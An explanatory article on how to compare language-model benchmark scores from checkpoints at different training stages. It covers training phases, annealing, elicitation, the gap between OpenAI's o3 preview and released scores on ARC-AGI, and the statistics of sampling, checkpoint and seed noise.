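# Comparing AI Models Captured at Different Training Stages: Separating Real Progress from Effects of Training Stage

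## Training stages, checkpoints and releases

An early copy of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, scored well below the version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations on April 7, 2026. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, part of the public argument over the model's hacking skills came from people quoting scores of different copies.

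Developers train a large language model in several phases over weeks or months and save copies along the way. Testers may receive any of these copies, so two models from different generations can reach them at different points in their training. A difference in scores may reflect real progress, unfinished training, a change in fine-tuning, a change in how the testers ran the test, or luck. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how training works.

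### The phases of training

A language model is a neural network whose weights are the strengths of the connections between its nodes. Training changes those weights in many small steps.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The loss measures the error. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the usual definition, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the next token is "sugar" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69 (using natural logarithms); if the model gave it 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Pretraining produces what the *International AI Safety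 Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, calls a base model. A base model has broad knowledge but only continues text.

Many developers then continue pretraining on specialized data such as mathematics, computer code and long documents. This period belongs with pretraining because the task is still to predict the next token. It has several names. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses "midtraining" when the specialized data is mixed with general data and "continued pretraining" when training switches completely to the specialized data, but notes that midtraining "lacks a standard definition".

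Post-training is any training after pretraining that changes the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, usually an early part of it, trains the model on worked examples of the behaviour developers want. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for Indian languages, describes the purpose of this step as teaching the "chat protocol", which covers following a request, giving a final answer, calling tools and keeping up a conversation. A checkpoint from before this step may contain the knowledge needed for a test and still fail it, because its answers are not in a form the grader accepts.

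In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from examples. Each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct.

The proportions of the stages vary a good deal, and so does their order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports about 47 days of pretraining for the 32-billion-parameter model, including midtraining and an extension to longer documents, and about 9 days of post-training. The family's step-by-step reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which covers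 six open models built at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes nearly the reverse order for the largest model. The team trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each on its own domain, merged their weights into one model, looked for remaining gaps, and closed them with supervised fine-tuning. A checkpoint labeled "after reinforcement learning" can therefore come near the end of one developer's process and in the middle of another's.

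Matching two models by training stage, meaning how far each has come through its planned training, is difficult because developers may name or divide the stages differently. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, reproduces guidance that includes this warning and defines a stage as any identifiable step that makes a substantive change to the model. Within one model's pretraining, the number of tokens processed is a workable scale. No such scale exists across post-training phases, so a comparison has to name the steps each checkpoint has been through.

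Developers can add safeguards at any of these points. They can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as an area of recent progress, and they can train the model to refuse harmful requests. Before release, they can also add filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Filters and system prompts do not change the model's weights. When Anthropic found weaknesses in how Claude Mythos 5, a later model, responded to users talking about suicide and self-harm, it addressed most of them by updating the claude.ai system prompt and left fixes through training to future releases. Someone testing that model on claude.ai before and after such an update could see a difference even though the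 model had not been trained further.

### Checkpoints and releases

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for studying training as well as the models it produces, and they describe even finished models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes".

Developers save many checkpoints, partly so that they can resume a run after a crash. They also test checkpoints during training to follow progress and catch skills that have got worse, and they choose among them. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints for its six models, 68 of them for the largest. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training step several times with different settings, so every step produced several candidates, only some of which were used. The report on the Indian-language models records what happened to each candidate.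 Two early rounds of fine-tuning became ancestors of the release. The developers discarded a continuation because of a fault in how they had split the data, and they started reinforcement learning from the second pass of a rebuilt round. A tested checkpoint may therefore come from a branch that the developer abandoned, rather than being an earlier version of the released model.

A release is the version of a model that a developer makes available to users. In closed development, it is often the only version outsiders see. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) looked for models with published checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and found very few. The Olmo and K2 projects are useful for studying training stages because they publish these checkpoints.

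Labels such as "preview", "early", "final" and "released" follow no common standard. "Claude Mythos Preview" is a product name that covers both the version partners received and earlier checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the developer's tests of that model, uses "first early version" for the one staff began to use on February 24, 2026. Epoch AI uses "early" for the internal checkpoint behind certain benchmark results. Readers can't tell from the word alone whether these are the same weights. "Final" is clearer in the system card, where results are for the final snapshot, including safeguards, unless the text states otherwise.

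A higher version number can mark a later training stage rather than a new generation. Ettinger and colleagues call one of their models Olmo 3.1 Think because it had more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 Think. Conversely, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 different names but one system card, and applied safety results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 "by extension". One set of published results can also mix checkpoints. For two of the smaller K2 models, the scores on two benchmarks come from later checkpoints than their other scores, saved after extra training to reduce repetitive loops.

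### The learning rate and annealing

How far a checkpoint has come depends on more than the amount of text that the model has processed. At each training step the algorithm works out the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how much each training update changes the model's weights. Large updates make progress quickly, but each one is based on a small sample of the data, and the weights keep jumping around a good setting. Annealing, which means gradually lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, lets them settle.

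*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes a common schedule in which the learning rate typically rises from near zero over the first 1 to 5% of steps, stays constant for most of the run, and falls over the last 10 to 20%. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a survey of training algorithms, cites experiments in which a disproportionate share of the improvement came during that final decline.

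*Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a very small model, describes a training run whose loss hardly moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, while the learning rate stayed at its peak. This was the intended effect of the schedule, though someone watching the run took it for a failure. Nearly all the remaining gains came while the learning rate decayed. Comparing two checkpoints from the flat stretch, tens of thousands of steps apart, would have shown almost no progress in the loss, while a comparison across the decay would have shown a large gain from far fewer steps.

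Developers can copy the checkpoint saved just before the decay and anneal the copy to see how good the model would be if training ended there, while the original continues on more data. An annealed checkpoint is a worse place to resume training because the learning rate has to rise again first. Some developers get the effect of annealing in other ways. For five of its six models, the K2 Team kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining and then averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints, which cancels much of the fluctuation in the weights. Developers can also anneal in post-training. The K2 Team lowered the learning rate again at the end of its largest model's final fine-tuning.

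### What a difference between two scores contains

A capability score is a number that summarises how well a model did on a set of tasks under stated conditions. The simplest is the share of tasks solved with one attempt at each. Another is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. A third is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work.

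Every such score belongs to a checkpoint together with the particular test that produced it. When two scores differ, the difference can come from five sources:

- Generation. One model has a better design, better data or more computation behind it, and would stay ahead if testers caught both models at the same training stage.
- Stage. One model had come further through its training when the developer saved it. More pretraining, annealing and post-training all count here.
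- Elicitation. The testers drew more out of one model, through better prompts, a higher effort setting, fine-tuning for the test, or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task).
- Test conditions. The tasks, the grading rules, the time limit or the number of attempts changed.
- Chance. The same model gives different answers on different runs, and a different sample of tasks would have given a different score.

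Test conditions can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, independently of its other attempts. Its pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@12 is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. Test conditions overlap slightly with elicitation, since a limit on how much text a model may produce could belong to either category. The choice of category matters little as long as the analyst counts the limit only once.

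For accounting purposes, the observed difference is the sum of the five parts. An invented example shows how the effects of generation and stage can hide each other. Model A scores 45 at the end of pretraining and 60 when finished. Its successor, model B, scores 62 at the end of pretraining and is not yet finished. The unfinished B is only 2 points ahead of the finished A, which looks like stagnation, but B is 17 points ahead when both are measured at the end of pretraining. The 2-point difference combines a generation effect of 17 with a stage effect of −15, which is negative because B was measured at an earlier stage than A.

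If B finishes at 74, the generation effect is 14 between the finished models, compared with 17 before post-training, because post-training added 15 points to A and only 12 to B. Both figures are correct, since a generation effect is always measured at a common stage and its size can depend on which stage the analyst picks. The other parts can interact in the same way. For example, a scaffold that prompts for tool calls may help a fine-tuned checkpoint a great deal but barely help a base model.

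### Capability and behaviour

Capability is what a model can do when testers elicit it well. Behaviour, which some developers call propensity, is what the model does by default. A model that can write working attack code but refuses has the capability, yet it scores low on a test that counts refusals as failures.

Developers who want to measure dangerous capabilities therefore also test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5, another of its models, could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run one unaided, and the fully trained version refused. The refusal alone would have shown how the model behaves, but not whether it could do the work. Behaviour also depends on the test setting. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions,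 than through Anthropic's programming interface without a system prompt.

Training can move capability and behaviour in opposite directions. Refusal training late in a run can lower a model's score on a hacking test while its underlying skill stays the same or grows, so an early checkpoint may outscore a more capable release. It is just as easy to underestimate the earlier model, since a base model may score low only because it has not yet been trained to answer questions. In both cases the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and how far it falls short of the true capability depends on how hard the testers tried to draw that capability out.

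## Deciding what the comparison must answer and which version was tested

Before comparing two models' scores, a reader has to decide what the comparison is for, because that determines which parts of the difference to remove. Measuring a company's progress means removing the effect of training stage, but a reader forecasting how a half-trained model will turn out needs to estimate that effect.

### Four questions for one pair of scores

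People usually want a pair of scores to answer one of these questions:

- How capable is this exact version?
- How capable will the model be when its developer finishes it?
- How fast is a developer, or the frontier (the best models from any developer), advancing?
- Does a particular training method work?

Each question needs a different comparator, the model or standard that the score is compared with. The invented models A and B illustrate all of them. A's score rose from 45 at the end of pretraining to 60 in the finished model, and B's rose from 62 to 74.

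Someone deciding whether to give partners access to a checkpoint needs to know what it can do now. The comparison is with a fixed standard, such as the score of skilled people on the same tasks or a danger threshold the developer set in advance. Correcting for training stage would be a mistake because the partners will use the model as it stands. The relevant result is therefore unfinished B's score of 62, provided the testers got the best performance they could from it.

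Forecasting a finished model's score requires scores from earlier models, both at the same point in training and at release. A gained 15 points after pretraining, so adding 15 to B's 62 gives a forecast of 77, but B finished at 74. A forecast based on one earlier model can easily miss by three points or more, since developers change their post-training from model to model and gains tend to shrink as scores approach 100.

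Measuring pace requires two models at the same stage, tested in the same way, and a date for each. Released models are the usual choice because outsiders can get them. By this measure, B's developer gained 14 points between the two releases. The baseline for frontier progress is the best score any developer had reached by the earlier date, which may belong to a rival's model. An early checkpoint can be dated by its capture or its release, and the choice changes the measured pace.

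To test a training method, the developer needs a control, which is a second copy of the same model trained from the same checkpoint with the same amount of computation but without the method. A and B can't serve as each other's controls because B may have had more data, a new design and a longer run as well as the new method. B could therefore score 14 points higher even if the method did nothing or did some harm.

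A comparator that suits one question can mislead when used to answer another. Unfinished model B's 2-point lead over finished model A is the right figure for someone choosing between the two today, but not for someone asking how fast models are improving.

### The record to compile for each score

It helps to fill in the same record for both scores before interpreting a gap between them. Developers of closed models usually publish the model's name, release date and effort setting (which controls how much the model reasons before it answers), but rarely how far training had gone.

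| Item | What to write down | Do developers usually publish it? | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step or compute | Tokens processed or total computation, and whether annealing had taken place | Rarely for closed models; open projects such as Olmo and K2 give much more | Call the stage unknown and don't correct for it |
| Post-training done | Each completed step, in order | In outline, seldom with amounts | Check that the model answers in the format the grader expects |
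| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and system prompt, each on or off | Often, in system cards | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Tools | Code execution, web search and so on | Usually | Rerun one model with and without them |
| Scaffold | Name and version | Often not for a developer's own scaffold | Rerun both models in a public one |
| Effort level | The setting's name and what it controls | Usually the name only | Compare every available level and give the range |
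| Token budget | Cap per attempt and number of attempts | Sometimes | Estimate it from total tokens or cost |
| Capture date | Day the developer saved the checkpoint | Rarely | Use the test date as the latest possible |
| Test date | Day the testers ran it | Sometimes; independent testers do more often | Use the publication date as the latest possible |
| Release date | Day users got access, and whether they got the same weights | The date yes, the weights seldom | Treat the tested version as unreleased |

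A blank is harmless only if the missing item could not plausibly produce a gap as large as the one observed. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) covers work with open models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The team kept one fine-tuned checkpoint fixed and changed only how it ran. Five changes raised the score from 28.19 to 44.03, and the largest single gain, 6.95 points, came from a new schedule of token caps. A different checkpoint, labelled "FINAL", scored 29.03 with the same five changes. A reader who saw only the scores of 28.19 and 29.03, without the settings, would have judged the two checkpoints about equal, but "FINAL" scored 15 points lower when both ran in the same setup. Each of the five steps rests on a single run, so the individual contributions are uncertain.

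Scaffolds can have effects of similar size. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified a publicly available scaffold that raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2 and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Seemingly minor settings can matter too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of puzzle games, once the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long session so that it can continue. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. Still, a 20-point gap on a benchmark of this kind means little if the scaffold behind one of the scores is unknown.

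Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which documents a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a good example of careful test documentation. It gives the full prompt, the software the model could use, the cap of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and the point (660,000 tokens) at which the model has to submit an answer. Its changelog shows that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold, because models were increasingly running into the limit, and reran a selection of recent strong models. Models that were not rerun still have scores from the smaller budget, so part of the gap between them and newer models may come from the cap. Connection failures should be recorded too. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, 8 of the 48 problems hit errors, and most of these probably counted as wrong answers.

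Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 12, 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A comparison should therefore include the benchmark's version number alongside the test date.

The hardest entry to fill in is often the most basic one, whether the tested weights are the ones users received. Under a policy updated on April 30, Arena (2026), a site that ranks models by users' blind votes, requires a developer that tests a model there before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and to do so within two weeks of the score's publication. Otherwise, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena's tables also separate entries that a careless reader would merge. In late November 2026, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of those tables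 by the Chinese news site IT之家, had separate rows for "Qwen 3.8 Max" and "Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902)", where the digits look like a build date. The two were 2 points apart, well inside the margin of error.

When an item is missing, the best remedy is to rerun the older model under the newer conditions, if it is still available. If that is impossible, the test date still gives the latest date the developer could have saved the checkpoint. Missing training information is harder to replace, because an outsider can't recover it from the score, and correcting the score for a guessed stage produces an unsupported number.

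### OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 and April 2025

OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 on December 20, 2024, and released a model of the same name on April 16, 2025. ARC Prize tested both on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and easier set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has two attempts to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The scores below come from 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize has not published but must send to developers' servers to test commercial models.

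ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the December figures. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two levels of compute, and it scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the April release scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. It calls the December model "o3-preview" to distinguish the two.

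In April, o3 at high effort gave no usable score. It returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize also noticed that the tasks that came back first were easier, which meant the 82% could not represent the whole set, and it kept the result off the leaderboard. Some months later, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported 60.8% for o3 at high effort and 59.3% for o3-pro, a costlier variant.

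| Version | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 6 samples per task ("low compute") | 75.7% |
| o3-preview | 1,024 samples per task ("high compute") | 87.5% |
| Released o3 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | Medium effort (93 of 100 tasks returned, the rest counted as wrong) | 53% |
| Released o3 | High effort, later run | 60.8% |
| o3-pro | High effort | 59.3% |

The words "low" and "high" mean different things for the two models. For o3-preview, they describe how many samples the system drew. ARC Prize reports 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks with 6 samples each, and 5.7 billion for 100 tasks with 1,024 samples each. Both work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the more expensive run made more attempts of the same average length. For the released model, the words describe reasoning effort, which controls how deeply the model reasons. The December table instead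 labels its runs by efficiency, so "high" there marks the cheaper run. Comparing low with low gives a drop of 35 points. Comparing the cheaper o3-preview run with the released model's best score gives a drop of 15, and the widest pairing in the table gives 46.

#### The differences ARC Prize names

ARC Prize lists five differences between the versions, based largely on what OpenAI told it:

- Model. The released o3 is a different model from the one ARC Prize tested in December.
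- Modality. The preview handled only text, and the release also takes images.
- Compute. OpenAI does not offer the preview's level of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, in the released product.
- Training on ARC tasks. OpenAI included 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in the preview's training. It did not train the released model on them directly, though ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely because the tasks are public.
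- Product tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned the released model for chat and other product uses, which can change a model's behaviour as well as its skill.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, a news report on the same findings, adds that OpenAI said the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

Together, these statements show that the released model is not the December model after more training. Further training would not have undone the training on ARC tasks or made the network smaller. OpenAI must have started from an earlier checkpoint or trained another model. The difference between the scores is therefore not strictly an effect of training stage, because neither version is a later stage of the other.

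#### What the public record cannot separate

The effect of training on the ARC tasks has the clearest test, which is to train the same model without them and run it under the same conditions. No result is available from such a test, and in December 2024 ARC Prize wrote that it had not yet tested a version trained that way. OpenAI staff said at the time that the tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had done no further fine-tuning for the benchmark on the final checkpoint. This is plausible, but a small share of the data can still teach a model the format and the kinds of rule to look for. Training on these tasks was allowed, since ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose and they are separate from the 100 tasks used for scoring.

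Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, pointed out two weeks before the release that OpenAI had published no ablation, meaning a comparison with that one ingredient removed. OpenAI still has not published one. Ord thought the ARC training could easily account for o3-preview's small lead over the trend of o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. (He wrote that the tasks came from the public test set, but ARC Prize's report specifies the training set.) His case also rested on cost, because ARC Prize had just raised its estimate for the cheaper run from about $20 to $200 per task, which made the score look much less exceptional for its price. ARC Prize has since repriced the run at about $26, using the rate for o3-pro, so the comparison with o1's trend would have to be redone.

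The effect of compute is only slightly easier to estimate. Going from 6 samples to 1,024, a little over seven doublings, raised o3-preview's score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. If the same rate held below 6 samples, using a single sample would have lowered the preview's score by about 4 points, leaving roughly 11 of the 15-point gap to the best released score for other causes. This estimate is rough because extra samples probably help more at the low end than near the top of the scale, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how one sample of the preview compares with one high-effort answer from the released model. The o3-pro result also suggests that compute explains only part of the gap, since o3-pro cost about eight times as much per task as o3 ($4.16 against $0.50) and scored no higher. But o3-pro was still far cheaper than the preview, and it may use the extra computation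 differently.

There is no evidence of how much each of the remaining differences contributes to the gap. Size, architecture, image input and chat tuning all changed together, and OpenAI has released no version with only some of these changes. Results on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark don't help either, because *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 3.0% at medium effort and advises treating anything below 5% as noise.

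#### Later attempts to explain the gap

A similar drop on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, makes the ARC training look less essential to the explanation, because training on grid puzzles has no obvious bearing on that test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3 in December, when earlier models had solved no more than 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model, in results published on April 18, 2025. Epoch AI gave three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems, possibly 180 where Epoch AI used 290.

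The case of o3-mini, a smaller model in the same family, suggests that such causes could be enough. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath at high effort when prompted to use a Python tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it scored 11% with Epoch AI's scaffold. As far as anyone has said, both organizations tested the same model, yet the scores differed by a factor of about three. The comparison is imperfect because the problem sets may also have differed, and Epoch AI said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

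By January 2026, ARC Prize had a new reason to take exposure to its puzzles seriously. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's matching of numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material and that this helped it, but they could not say by how much. It is also unclear how much "indirect exposure" helped the released o3, so even that model would be an imperfect control for the preview.

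None of this work reran o3-preview, and the gap remains unexplained in its parts.

#### What the o3 scores can still answer

The scores of 75.7% and 87.5% are sound measures of what o3-preview could do at the settings tested, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on unpublished tasks and the sample counts are public. Customers choosing a model in 2025 needed the released version's scores. The December scores were no guide to what they could buy, because they were at least 15 points higher than the release's. Under Arena's current rule, the preview's score would have been removed, because nearly four months passed before the release and the released model was different.

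The measured pace of progress depends heavily on which version of o3 is used. *OpenAI's o3*, a December 2024 newsletter article from Interconnects, lists o1 at high effort at 32% and the two o3 preview runs at 76% and 87%. The gain from o1 to the larger preview run is 55 points, but the gain between the released versions of o1 and o3, both at high effort, is about 29. The smaller figure is still a large gain and is the better estimate of how far OpenAI's products had advanced, though "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in both models and 100 tasks leave room for chance. Whether training on the ARC tasks worked is the one question for which the o3 scores provide no comparator.

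The o3 figures are now old. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newer model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a much later puzzle-game benchmark, and named the scaffold beside the score.

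## Testing whether the difference exceeds chance

The released o3 scored 1.5 points higher than o3-pro on ARC Prize's 100 semi-private puzzles. With 100 tasks, chance alone typically shifts a score near 60% by about 5 points, so the gap is not evidence that o3 is the better model. An analyst needs to know how large a gap chance could produce before attributing a gap to generation or training stage.

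Chance enters a comparison of checkpoints in three ways:

- Sampling noise. The score depends on luck in the model's answers and in the choice of tasks.
- Checkpoint noise. Scores jump up and down between neighbouring saves of one training run.
- Seed noise. A developer who repeats a training run with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, ends up with a somewhat different model.

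Which sources of variation matter depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to give partners one particular checkpoint has to allow only for sampling noise, because the weights will not change. Someone measuring a developer's pace or testing a training method also has to allow for the chance that a slightly later checkpoint or a second training run would have scored differently.

### Sampling noise

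Suppose a model solves a task with probability p, and testers score each attempt as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average result is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from p, works out to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n:

variance of the score = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the typical size of the error. For p = 0.6 and n = 100 it is 4.9 points, and for p = 0.3 and n = 10 it is 14.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

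The formula combines two sources of random variation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates. Prediction noise comes from changes in the model's answers from run to run, and data noise comes from the choice of tasks. Testers can measure prediction noise by asking the model the same questions again with a new seed, but this doesn't measure data noise because the tasks stay the same. Someone who cares only about those tasks can ignore data noise, but most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability.

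An invented example shows how prediction noise and data noise add up. A benchmark draws 100 tasks from a large pool. The model solves each task in the easy half of the pool 90% of the time and each task in the hard half 10% of the time. Its long-run score is 50%, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 5 points for one run. The prediction variance per task is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The data variance per task is 0.4² = 0.16, because every task's success rate is 0.4 away from the average. They sum to 0.25, which is p(1 − p) for p = 0.5. Dividing each variance by 100 tasks and taking square roots gives 3 points of prediction noise and 4 points of data noise. Running the same 100 tasks ten times would cut the prediction noise to about 1 point, but the total would only fall from 5 points to 4.1.

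### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Data noise shrinks a great deal when both models attempt the same tasks. If the draw happens to include many hard tasks, both scores drop and the gap between them hardly moves. In symbols, for two scores A and B:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. It is zero when the models attempt separate sets of tasks, and the gap between two models like the one in the example would then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If they attempt the same 100 tasks and find the same ones hard, the data noise cancels and the standard deviation falls to 4.2 points. Averaging ten runs of each model would reduce it to 1.3, because only prediction noise remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that paired comparison can reveal differences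 several times smaller than unpaired comparison can. Pairing helps less when the models have different strengths, because the size of the gap then depends on which tasks were sampled.

A paired test needs each model's result on every task, not just the totals. Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks and model B solves 60. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.10. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in the expected direction, if the models were equally good. Many researchers look for a value below 0.05.) Suppose also that both models solved 45 tasks, both failed 35, only A solved 5 and only B solved 15. The 80 tasks on which they agree don't help show which model is better. On the other 20, equally good models would split like coin tosses, and the chance of 15 or more going to B is 0.02. This is called McNemar's test. Developers often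 publish only totals, so readers usually have to use the weaker unpaired test.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Test scores would fluctuate during training even without sampling noise. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining on Japanese, English and computer code. They tested checkpoints saved every few hundred to a thousand steps on nine categories of task. Scores rose over the long run, but in every category except machine translation they also fluctuated between checkpoints until the end of training. Answers to individual questions switched between right and wrong long after the early phase.

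For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average over all categories had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across the last fifth of the checkpoints. The standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions and 0.5 for mathematical reasoning. Part of this spread may be real improvement, because the model was still learning. Nishida and colleagues also computed the average absolute change in score from one checkpoint to the next. It didn't consistently decline with model size, so larger models don't necessarily give steadier scores, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

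Checkpoint noise also inflates published scores when developers pick the checkpoint that scored highest. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would on average be about 2 points above the mean. Part of that lead is luck on the benchmark used to choose the checkpoint, so the lead would shrink on fresh questions. Comparing one model's best checkpoint with another's last one therefore favours the first model.

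### Noise between training runs

Repeating a large pretraining run to see how much the result varies would cost as much as the original, so developers rarely do it. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether checkpoint noise, the variation among the final checkpoints of a single run, could serve as a cheaper substitute. They trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and compared the spread between these runs with the checkpoint noise on each benchmark.

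Across benchmarks, the spread among final checkpoints correlated with the noise from starting weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). A benchmark whose scores vary more at the end of one run is therefore likely to vary more between runs too. But the two spreads can still differ in size, so the final checkpoints are better for ranking benchmarks by noisiness than for putting an exact error bar on a second run.

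Other studies with repeated seeds differ on how much the seed affects scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times and got benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found large differences on individual benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Averaging over many benchmarks probably explains much of the difference between the two findings, since lucky and unlucky results partly cancel.

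Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning procedure three times on a small Gemma model from Google, and the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points on every benchmark, well below the gain from the method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found much larger variation when it repeated a fine-tuning recipe with new seeds. Its 1,000-question benchmark had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The project had been treating differences between recipes as real effects without checking how much identical reruns would vary. In that setting, a gap of 4 or 5 points between two fine-tuned checkpoints could come entirely from the seed, even though it exceeds the benchmark's sampling error.

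Pairing runs by seed helps, as pairing results by task does. To test whether a short first phase on artificial data improves a model, the synthetic pre-pretraining study trained one copy with the phase and one without it for each seed. The average score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which is far steadier than a comparison of unmatched runs would suggest. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have suggested either that the phase helps with grammar or that it hurts.

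### Choosing a benchmark that can show the difference

Noise matters only relative to the differences that a benchmark can reveal, so Heineman and colleagues measured both. They define noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores across its final checkpoints, divided by their mean. Signal is the largest score gap between any two models of similar training compute, also divided by the mean. The ratio of signal to noise is roughly the number of standard deviations between the best model and the worst. The study covers 30 benchmarks. Its abstract gives 375 models, while Ai2's summary, *Signal and Noise*, gives 465 models and 900,000 evaluation results.

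Heineman and colleagues then tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often small models rank training datasets in the same order as large models do. Developers often train two small models on different data and use the better one's data for a large model, which works only if the ranking holds at the larger size. The team compared rankings using models of several sizes trained on each of 25 datasets. Across benchmarks, the ratio had an R² of 0.63 with the rate of agreement, while signal alone and noise alone had little relation to it.

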